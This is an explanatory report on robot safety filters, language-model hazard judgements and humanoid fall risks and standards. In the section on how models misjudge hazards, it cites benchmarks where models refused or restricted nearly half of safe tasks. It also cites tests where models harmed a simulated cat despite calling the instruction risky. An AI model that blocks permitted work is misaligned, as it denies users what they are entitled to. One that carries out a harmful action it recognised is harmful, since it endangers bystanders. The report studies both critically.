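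In 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. Overall task success rose from 49.1 to 55.5 per cent, partly because fewer runs ended early because of a collision. But in the group of tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Some runs failed because the policy kept directing the robot to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

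They also ran the filter on a real arm that put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm completed the task twice without the function falling to zero. This demonstration doesn't measure how often the filter works. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the sensors capturing every obstacle, and that avoiding a fast enough obstacle could require a speed the arm can't reach.

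The software deletes the area around the banana from the map so that the arm can touch the banana. This might also remove a hand reaching for it from the map. A filter for a robot that handles objects needs some exception of this kind, and the exception applies where a person's hand is likely to be.

Some filters use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to decide what counts as an obstacle. Park, Zhang and colleagues (*Your Model Already Knows*, 2026) point out that this is too slow to repeat during a motion, so such filters can't follow moving obstacles. Their method instead reads the intended target from signals inside the vision-language-action (VLA) model at every step and treats everything else as an obstacle.

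Vision-language models are also unreliable at judging danger. Wang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested three of them on recognising or predicting collisions in video clips. The best score was 56 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for a human expert.

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), standards such as ISO 10218 rule out using VLAs as unconstrained controllers in industry, so VLAs have to work with certified safety mechanisms. None of the experimental filters above is certified.

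### A learned system on a production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, written entirely by employees of the robot's manufacturer, Neuromeka, describes the system closest to everyday use. Two arms inserted and soldered cables in electric motors on a working production line, without a fence. They finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Each motor took 159 seconds when nobody interrupted them, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

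Learned controllers gripped the motors, threaded the cables and guided the soldering iron. Each needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data. A version of π0.5 trained on the same data did worse than these controllers, and on cable insertion it also did worse than conventional vision-based control.

The arms stop when someone enters the work area and slow to 70 per cent of normal speed when someone is in a zone that extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second crosses 0.3 metres in about 0.2 seconds, so safety also depends on the arms moving slowly enough for contact to be harmless. One arm holds a soldering iron, which can burn someone even when contact energy stays within its limits.

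The zones are fixed, but a neural network detects whether anyone is in them, so the fixed rules don't protect a person the network misses. Neuromeka's team calls this monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

### What people still have to specify

People must still specify some of a learning robot's behaviour, but not its motions. Nobody wrote a rule for getting around the person in Thumm and Althoff's simulation, or for threading a flexible cable through a hole less than a millimetre wider than the cable.

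But the Neuromeka engineers still divided the job into steps, wrote the program that orders them, and defined when each step counts as finished. Two of the 324 cable operations failed, both because the system classified a cable as fully inserted too early. The designers of handover rules had the same difficulty defining when a person is "holding" an object.

With reinforcement learning, engineers have to express their intent in the reward. Suppose the arm at the bench learns to carry the cup with Thumm and Althoff's reward, and the path around the laptop is 0.2 metres longer than the path across it. At 0.5 metres per second, the detour takes 0.4 seconds, or two more actions, which lowers the total reward by 2, so the policy learns to cross the laptop. The engineers can add a penalty of 3 for crossing, but then they are choosing weights again, with all the difficulties of a hand-written cost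 function.

Oh and colleagues' theorem guarantees only the highest reward that safe behaviour can achieve. If the reward omits the laptop, perfect training produces the fastest safe way to carry water over it.

When a robot learns by imitation, the demonstrations have to show what the demonstrator intends. Huang and colleagues' direct-path demonstrations included obstacles that were never in the way, and the resulting policies hit the obstacle in all 80 runs with familiar obstacles and no safety filter. A policy trained only with a laptop at the far end of the bench may likewise carry the cup over a laptop in the middle. Varied demonstrations make the policy more robust, but the demonstrator has to keep the cup clear of the laptop in every one, or the policy learns that passing over it is acceptable.

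The filter enforces only the constraints it was given. If an engineer added a laptop to its list of obstacles, the filter would keep the arm from touching the laptop but still let it carry a cup of water 30 centimetres above the keyboard.

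## Common-sense constraints supplied by language models

A semantic constraint depends on what objects are as well as where they are. For example, a rule might forbid a robot from carrying water over a laptop, even when nothing would touch.

An engineer could write such rules by hand, but it would take a long time. If the arm may carry any of 20 objects past any of 20 others, and two objects can stand in 12 spatial relationships, such as above, under or around, someone has to make 20 × 20 × 12 = 4,800 judgements. At ten seconds each, this takes more than 13 hours, and every new object to carry adds 240 more judgements. Each answer depends on the objects, since a lit candle is dangerous under a balloon but a dry sponge is safe almost anywhere.

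Large language models can make such judgements because their training text contains a lot about water, fire and electronics. A robot still needs a way to turn the models' answers into limits on its motion.

### From camera images to a list of rules

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a safety filter that does this. The 12 relationships in the count above come from their system, which works in four steps:

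1. A depth camera records 50 to 200 images of the scene. Software separates the objects, builds a three-dimensional cloud of points for each, and picks the closest label from a fixed list of categories.
2. The software asks a language model, GPT-4o, which spatial relationships between the carried object and each object in the scene are unsafe. It also asks where the arm should be cautious and whether the arm may rotate what it is carrying.
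3. Each answer becomes a forbidden region, a limit on how fast the arm may approach one, or a penalty for rotation.
4. While the arm moves, the filter replaces each command with the closest one that satisfies the constraints. It does this 45 times a second.

For a cup of water and a laptop, the language model's answers are that moving the cup above the laptop is unsafe, that the arm should be cautious near the laptop, and that it should not rotate the cup freely. If the arm is holding a dry sponge instead, it may pass over the laptop and rotate freely.

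### "Above the laptop" as an inequality

To give "above" a shape, the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a closed surface around both sets. The surface is a superquadric, a type of shape that ranges from an ellipsoid to a box with rounded corners. With one choice of shape parameters, its formula is:

g = (x/a)⁴ + (y/b)⁴ + (z/c)⁴

Here x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the region, and a, b and c are half the region's width, depth and height. The value of g is below 1 inside the surface and above 1 outside it. "Do not pass above the laptop" therefore becomes:

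h = g − 1 ≥ 0

For example, a region standing on the bench might be 0.36 metres wide, 0.26 metres deep and 2 metres high. A gripper 0.3 metres above the bench is then 0.7 metres below the region's centre. Over the middle of the laptop, g is 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so h is −0.76 and the filter forbids the position. If the gripper is 0.25 metres to the side of the middle, g is 3.96 and h is 2.96, so the filter allows it.

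The function h is a control barrier function, like the one Parma and colleagues use for the distance to a person. The filter limits how fast it may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues let h fall at a rate of up to h² per second normally and ¼h² near objects that call for caution. For the region above, that gives these maximum speeds straight towards its side:

| Distance from the region | Normal | Cautious |
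|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.24 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.05 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

The fitted shape only approximates the word's meaning. At a height of 30 centimetres, the example region extends 17 centimetres to either side of the laptop's middle, but at 3 centimetres above the bench it extends only 10 centimetres because its end is rounded. A boxier surface would reduce this error, and Brunke and colleagues fit separate surfaces to the keyboard and the screen. The inequality restricts only one point at the end of the arm, so the region must be large enough to allow for the cup's width.

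The rule against tilting is weaker. Brunke and colleagues put it in the filter's cost function because a hard limit could leave the arm with no permitted command, so the filter can still tilt the cup if that helps it satisfy the other constraints. In one scene, the median rotation speed was 75 per cent lower with a cup of water than with a sponge.

### Tests with remote control and learned policies

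In the first experiment, an operator steered a seven-joint arm by remote control. Each method had 40 runs across eight combinations of scene and carried object. For five of these combinations, the table gives the average share of time the arm violated a constraint.

| Scene | Carried object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
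| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column show that the filter enforced the rules it had. They don't cover tilting, which was only penalised, or any hazard for which the language model proposed no rule. The high figures without a filter suggest that the operator steered into forbidden regions to test the filter. In a user study where people moved a bottle, rules were violated for only 5 per cent of the time without the filter and never with it. People completed 132 moves an hour with the filter, compared with 120 without.

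Brunke and colleagues also trained diffusion policies for five tasks in a real kitchen. The semantic filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. A filter that only prevented collisions did not rule out these actions.

They measured the language model's judgement separately, on a dataset with more than 50 correct constraints. Two ways of querying the model gave very different results:

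| Query | Correct constraints found | Proposed constraints that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list at once | 78% | 29% |
| One relationship at a time | 99% | 60% |

At the second row's rates, the model would find nearly all of 50 real constraints and add about 33 unnecessary ones. An unnecessary constraint usually forces only a detour, but on a crowded bench a few could block every route. The 99 per cent is probably an overestimate, since Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the results on their validation data were good enough. On the robot, they repeated each query about a spatial relationship and took a majority vote.

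### Restricting the model to predefined actions

In Brunke and colleagues' system, a person or a policy chooses the motion. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets a language model choose the robot's actions, but only from a short list.

If the instruction is to pour water into the cup on the right, the model (Claude Sonnet 4) outputs which container to pour from, which to pour into, and whether to pour at all. It never outputs a position or a path. The interface is typed, so each field accepts only certain kinds of value. Software rejects a request that lacks a field, names an object the camera hasn't found, or exceeds a limit such as the maximum tilt.

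An accepted request starts a fixed sequence of picking up, moving, pouring and putting back. A motion planner looks for a way to carry out each step and checks that the step is within reach and free of collisions before the arm moves. If two cups fit the instruction, the model can prompt the user to choose one, but it can't move the arm until the user answers.

Hong and colleagues compared the system with a fixed script and with the same model choosing its own order of actions. Each figure comes from ten runs on a real robot arm.

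| Pouring task | Full system | Fixed script | Model chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Different materials | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

The script did slightly better on the simplest task, where there was little to interpret. Much of the full system's success came from retrying after a failed plan. Without retries, its average fell to 25 per cent.

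The system also moved fruit into a bowl in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, it incorrectly estimated the fruit's position near the edge of the camera's view. The arm collided with something even though the motion had passed the planner's checks, which cover only the scene it has reconstructed. The planner also doesn't model how liquid flows, and the system doesn't monitor the pour to correct it.

A typed interface limits what the model can request, but it doesn't ensure that the request is sensible. For example, Hong and colleagues' planner could still approve a path that carries the water over a laptop, unless an engineer added regions like those of Brunke and colleagues to its checks.

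### A filter that takes the constraint as text

Users may also want to state a constraint themselves. The easiest way would be to add it to the instruction for a vision-language-action model, but Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that such additions can have little effect on the robot's actions. A navigation system in *From Words to Safety* (2025) instead converts free-form instructions into settings for predefined constraint templates, and a separate filter enforces the resulting constraints.

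Tabbara and colleagues trained one filter to take the written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box", directly as input along with camera images. For each proposed action, a neural network estimates how close the robot would come to breaking the constraint if it took that action and then acted as safely as possible. If the estimated margin is too small, the filter samples other actions and, among those that pass, picks the one closest to the original. This is a learned version of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure.

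All the tests were simulations, with 50 scenes per task. In two of the three tasks, the arm had to avoid named objects while it moved a block to a goal or wiped a dirty patch. In the third, it had to stack coloured blocks in a stated order. With camera images, the arm picked up the blocks in that order in 80 per cent of runs with three blocks and 64 per cent with four. The table shows the results with camera images for moving a block and wiping.

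| Task | Measure | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Runs with a collision | 76% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Runs completed | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping | Runs with a collision | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% |

The filter prevented some collisions, but it also kept the robot from doing much of its work. Perception was only part of the problem, because a version that received the exact positions of all objects still collided in 46 and 48 per cent of runs. The filter sometimes steered the arm away from one obstacle and into another. With images alone, it often failed to distinguish an arm touching an object from one in front of it.

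The controller did respond to the text of the constraint. In a separate test, it steered the arm towards an object that the constraint either named or left out. When the task was to move a block to a goal, the arm hit the named object in 26 per cent of runs and the unnamed one in 74 per cent. With objects absent from training, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so most of the difference disappeared.

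Choosing an action took about 220 milliseconds, although the control rate allowed only 50, and the simulator paused until the filter finished. A real arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 11 centimetres during those 220 milliseconds. The filter also can't guarantee safety, because the network only estimates the margin. The network was trained on avoiding named objects and grasping blocks in a given order, so a rule such as "don't carry water above the laptop" would be a new type of constraint.

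### What the proof covers

Brunke and colleagues' filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep the gripper outside the forbidden region if the gripper starts outside it, the arm follows the commanded joint speeds, and a permitted command always exists. The proof takes the inequality as given, so it doesn't cover how the system arrived at it.

The list of constraints may be incomplete. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a reusable library of written safety rules and acknowledge that no fixed library covers every situation. The software that selects rules for a task can also leave out a critical one. In their system, a second model inspects each plan, adds missing rules and sends the plan back. After three failed inspections, the robot calls for human help. Another automated reviewer must approve new rules before they enter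 the library. However, two models trained on similar data may well overlook the same hazard.

The labels can be wrong too. If the software labels a closed laptop as a book, the language model supplies constraints for a book. Brunke and colleagues also assume that only the robot moves things in the scene. If the person slides the laptop 40 centimetres along the bench after the camera has mapped it, the forbidden region stays where the laptop was.

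*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes CORE, a system that keeps inferring rules from new images as the robot moves. Its safety guarantee is probabilistic and allows for errors in perception. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, discuss CORE's 30 trials on a four-legged robot. The failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

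Some hazards can't be described in the available vocabulary. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table. Rules about "above", "under" and "around" don't describe how the cord connects the lamp to the pitcher, and the cameras may not detect the connection.

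Even a correct rule about the laptop can conflict with protecting the person. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. In the extra 0.14 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 22 centimetres, so the arm has to start braking earlier. If it can't, it should stop hard, even if the water spills.

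### How often current models misjudge hazards

Models newer than GPT-4o also tend to invent more hazards than they miss. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) tested the leading models of the time. Three of them identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3 per cent of the time on average. Two of the three scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower at recognising risks in videos. When asked to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum load, models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

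*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,092 tasks, each with one computer-generated image. The model had to decide whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead under constraints it specified. A fully correct answer also had to identify the risk and propose a workable next step.

| Model | Went ahead when it shouldn't have | Restricted a safe task | Fully correct |
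|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 47.0% | 51.5% |

A robot that relied on these judgements would seldom ignore a hazard, but it would hesitate over nearly half of its harmless jobs.

Recognising a hazard is also easier than writing a usable constraint. Cui and colleagues tested models on a second set of tasks, each with several images. When a model had correctly decided to add constraints and had identified the risk, its constraints or next action were still inadequate in 20.2 per cent of such cases for Claude Opus 5.5 and 27.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The test was lenient, since a model had to cover only half of the expected constraints.

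A model may also recognise a danger when asked about it but fail to avoid it when controlling a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. GPT-6 Astra called this risky when asked. When it controlled the robot arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

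| Model | Called the instruction risky | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 39.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 23.8% |

Across all twelve models that controlled the arm through motion commands, the notes written during about half of the harmful runs did not mention the victim or the hazard. This supports asking about hazards in a separate step before the arm moves, as Brunke and colleagues do. But Chang and colleagues asked about risk only for hazardous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 per cent. The high rate of restricted tasks in Cui and colleagues' results suggests that some of these correct answers came from general caution.

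Training a model to check a robot's actions can give a better balance between missed hazards and false alarms. The checker in *WAtcher* (2026) missed 5 of 100 hazards and wrongly flagged 6 of 200 safe actions. However, it only judges whether a proposed series of commands will lead to a hazard within about a second. A level cup can cross a keyboard in that time without spilling, so this kind of check could still approve the path over the laptop.

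## Humanoid robots, for which stopping is not always safe

An arm bolted to a bench can brake as hard as its motors allow, even if that spills the cup of water it is carrying. A two-legged robot carrying the same cup may fall if it brakes that hard, and will probably fall if someone cuts its power.

### Why a stopped humanoid can still be dangerous

Ordinary machines become safe when they lose power. A robot arm's base holds it up, for example, and brakes usually lock its joints. A standing humanoid can fall if it loses power, because it needs working motors, sensors and software to keep correcting its balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the fail-passive gap.

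Freezing the joints in the middle of a stride doesn't work either, because the body keeps moving forward and tips over the front foot. A simple model treats the robot as a single mass at height h, moving at speed v. To come to rest above its foot, the robot has to place that foot this far ahead of the mass:

x = v√(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity. With the mass 0.9 metres up and a walking speed of 1 metre per second, x is 0.30 metres. If the foot is in the air when the stop command arrives, the robot has to finish the step before it can stop. At 0.4 metres per second, x is only 0.12 metres, which may lie within the foot already on the ground. Ding and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the walking speed.

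The safety argument for SARA shield assumes that a stopped arm can safely stay still indefinitely. A humanoid standing still can fall if a sensor fails or someone bumps into it. Every verified stop would therefore leave it in a hazardous state, so the argument doesn't show that people near a humanoid are safe.

### How far a fall reaches

If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall replaced the arm at the bench and tipped over rigidly about its feet, its head would land 1.7 metres away. It could fall in any direction, so people would have to stay out of a circle of about 9 square metres.

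The fixed arm had to be still whenever the person was within 0.49 metres. Adding the humanoid's height raises that distance to about 2.2 metres, measured from its feet. The person could walk right up to the arm once it had stopped, but a humanoid that stands still can fall on anyone within that larger distance. Requiring people to stay outside it would exclude most shared tasks, since two people passing parts across a bench are usually less than a metre apart.

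A humanoid's height is only a rough guide to how far it reaches when it falls. It may crumple and land closer, or stumble a step and land farther away. Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). It can work at heights of up to 2.2 metres, so if it fell with its arms raised, it could hit someone that far away.

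Limiting the contact energy doesn't solve the problem. If Digit 5's centre of mass is at half its height, a fall releases about 1,100 joules, more than 2,000 times the limit for blunt contact with a hand. Even if only a hundredth of that energy went into the person, that would still be over 20 times the limit. The pendulum tests behind SARA shield's limits for free contact used effective masses of up to 6.4 kilograms, so they provide little evidence about being hit by a falling humanoid.

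### The part of the stop that nobody can certify

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something crossed the curtain, a safety controller sent a wireless command, and the robot's balancing software stopped the robot while keeping it upright.

They compared this system with a conventional Siemens emergency stop:

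| Part of the system | Conventional stop: dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the need to stop | 0.9 | Established methods apply |
| Processing the signal | 5.0 | Established methods apply |
| Stopping the machine | 1.5, using two switches that cut the power | No figure |

The missing figure depends on the balancing software's failure rate, which nobody has established. The computer on board the G1 that receives the stop command isn't designed for safety functions either.

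The conventional stop is a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their standing halt to category 1, but it seems closer to category 2, which leaves the power on. Emergency stops normally have to be category 0 or 1.

To test the halt, the team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes in 12 trials are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. The team did not measure the stopping distance at different speeds, leaving that to a later study.

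The stop is also slow. The team calculates a worst case of about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill, including up to 1 second for the robot's stopping movement. They allow 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, but the system's settings permit a delay of up to 192 milliseconds. With that longer delay, the worst case is 1.27 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time. This distance is more than the shorter side of the cell, and it doesn't include how far the robot could reach if it fell.

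### Sitting, kneeling and knowing when it is possible to stop

The safety argument applies again if every emergency manoeuvre ends in a posture the robot can hold without power, such as sitting on the floor. The planner must then ensure that the robot can always reach such a posture.

Digit 5 already lowers itself when people come near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg report, mentions stopping and sitting but doesn't give the time either takes.

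The time matters because the person keeps walking while the robot kneels. If the 1.7-metre robot needs 1.27 seconds to detect someone and kneel, it has to detect them at least 3.7 metres away to be kneeling before they enter the circle. This could work in a warehouse aisle where people occasionally pass, but at a shared bench the robot would spend most of its time kneeling.

The robot also needs a way to predict whether it can complete the manoeuvre from its present state. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that picks up an object, carries it and puts it down. They took states from the task and simulated an emergency stop from each one. A stop succeeded if the robot reached a standing posture with its arms in a set position, without falling, hitting anything or exceeding its joint limits.

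In one set of evenly sampled states from the real robot's movements, 35 per cent of the simulated stops failed. In the simulation experiments, stops typically failed because the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, as the stopping controller did not account for the robot's surroundings. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Lowering the arms safely can therefore be as important as keeping balance.

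The network can trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which it can no longer stop safely. In tests on five new recordings from the real robot, the network detected 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30 per cent of the safe ones. In simulation, it detected 88.8 per cent of unsafe states, but only 74.7 per cent when floor friction was higher, because the robot tripped over the edges of its feet in ways absent from the training data.

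Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, a safety integrity level, because its strictest setting recognised over 99 per cent of unsafe states in simulation. That setting also rejected 38 per cent of safe states. A safety integrity level concerns dangerous failures of the whole safety function, including the computer and the stopping controller, so the network's accuracy alone can't establish that the monitor meets SIL 2. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, wrote five months later that such a monitor does not by itself support certification.

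### Changing the robot or the workspace

Building a humanoid robot lighter can make injuries from a fall less severe, but it can't make the fall harmless by the standards that apply to robot arms. For a fall to release less than the 0.49-joule limit for a hand, a 1.7-metre robot with its centre of mass halfway up would have to weigh less than 60 grams.

Another option is to put the arms and torso on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power. The robot then can't climb stairs, but it can stop like an ordinary machine. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines.

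Sensors all over the body could help detect contacts that the cameras miss. Generative Bionics, an Italian company, covers its Gene.01 humanoid with a skin that detects proximity, force, pressure and temperature, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Such a skin could detect that the robot is pressing someone against a wall, but it can't stop a fall that has already started. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027.

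Keeping people and robots in separate zones is the most dependable method, but it takes a lot of space. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that customers can't surround each of 150 robots with "10-by-20" plexiglass walls. If those dimensions are in feet, each cell would cover about 19 square metres, and 150 cells would cover about 2,800 square metres. Each cell would also be narrower than the circle Digit 5 could fall across, so the walls would have to withstand the robot falling against them.

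### The unfinished standard

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the mobility hazards of humanoids, so ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. It will not cover robots in homes or public places, or robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls.

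In June 2026 the project was at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had started consulting on a draft. The draft still needs the committee's agreement, a wider vote and final approval. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gave a timeline of up to four years. In December 2026, Robotics & Automation News reported that international safety standards for humanoids were still in development.

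Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans to develop a second part on integrating these robots into workplaces, where many decisions about distances and barriers arise. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a planned European version of Part 1 on its project page, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a broader draft plan to produce those standards by 2028, with safety as one of several subjects.

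### How Agility keeps people away from its robots

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company's safety system developed. The third generation of its Digit robot initially had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell when it lost communication with the controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to a controlled stop before losing power.

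Agility did not think even this was enough to guarantee people's safety. At the time of that account, before the launch of Digit 5, all the robots Agility had deployed worked behind physical barriers whenever their movement or balance posed a risk. According to Automation World, customers such as the logistics company GXO and the bearing manufacturer Schaeffler used Digit inside defined work zones.

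Agility launched Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. The company calls this cooperative safety, meaning the robot and the person share a space but stay a safe distance apart. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* contrasts this with collaborative safety, in which both can touch the same part at the same time. Digit 5 is therefore meant to share a factory floor with people, not to hand someone a cup across a bench.

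### Whether shared work should wait for the standard

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and that new frameworks are urgently needed. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, notes that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and that the one for service robots doesn't cover industry. Without a common standard, each manufacturer has to decide for itself how reliable a robot's balance should be and how to test it.

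The argument for going ahead is that companies can already assess the risks of a particular robot in a particular place. Ding and colleagues show that established methods work for the light curtain and the safety controller around a humanoid. A 2026 part of the US standard for industrial mobile robots, listed by ANSI, sets out what users must do to operate them safely in their workplace. Agility told Automation World that the ISO timetable is not delaying its efforts to get Digit out of its work zone.

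The existing methods seem sufficient for a robot behind a strong barrier, because nobody's safety depends on its balance. Without a barrier, someone has to show that the robot rarely falls when a person is within reach. If an assessor applied the PL d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours to falls, and people were always within reach, the robot would have to run for about 3 million hours without a fall to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met the limit. Agility's robots had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026.

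A limited deployment needs less evidence. If people were within reach only 1 per cent of the time, and falls were no more likely then, about 30,000 hours without a fall would be enough. Agility's total exceeds that, but most or all of those hours come from earlier models, and Digit 5 has redesigned legs.
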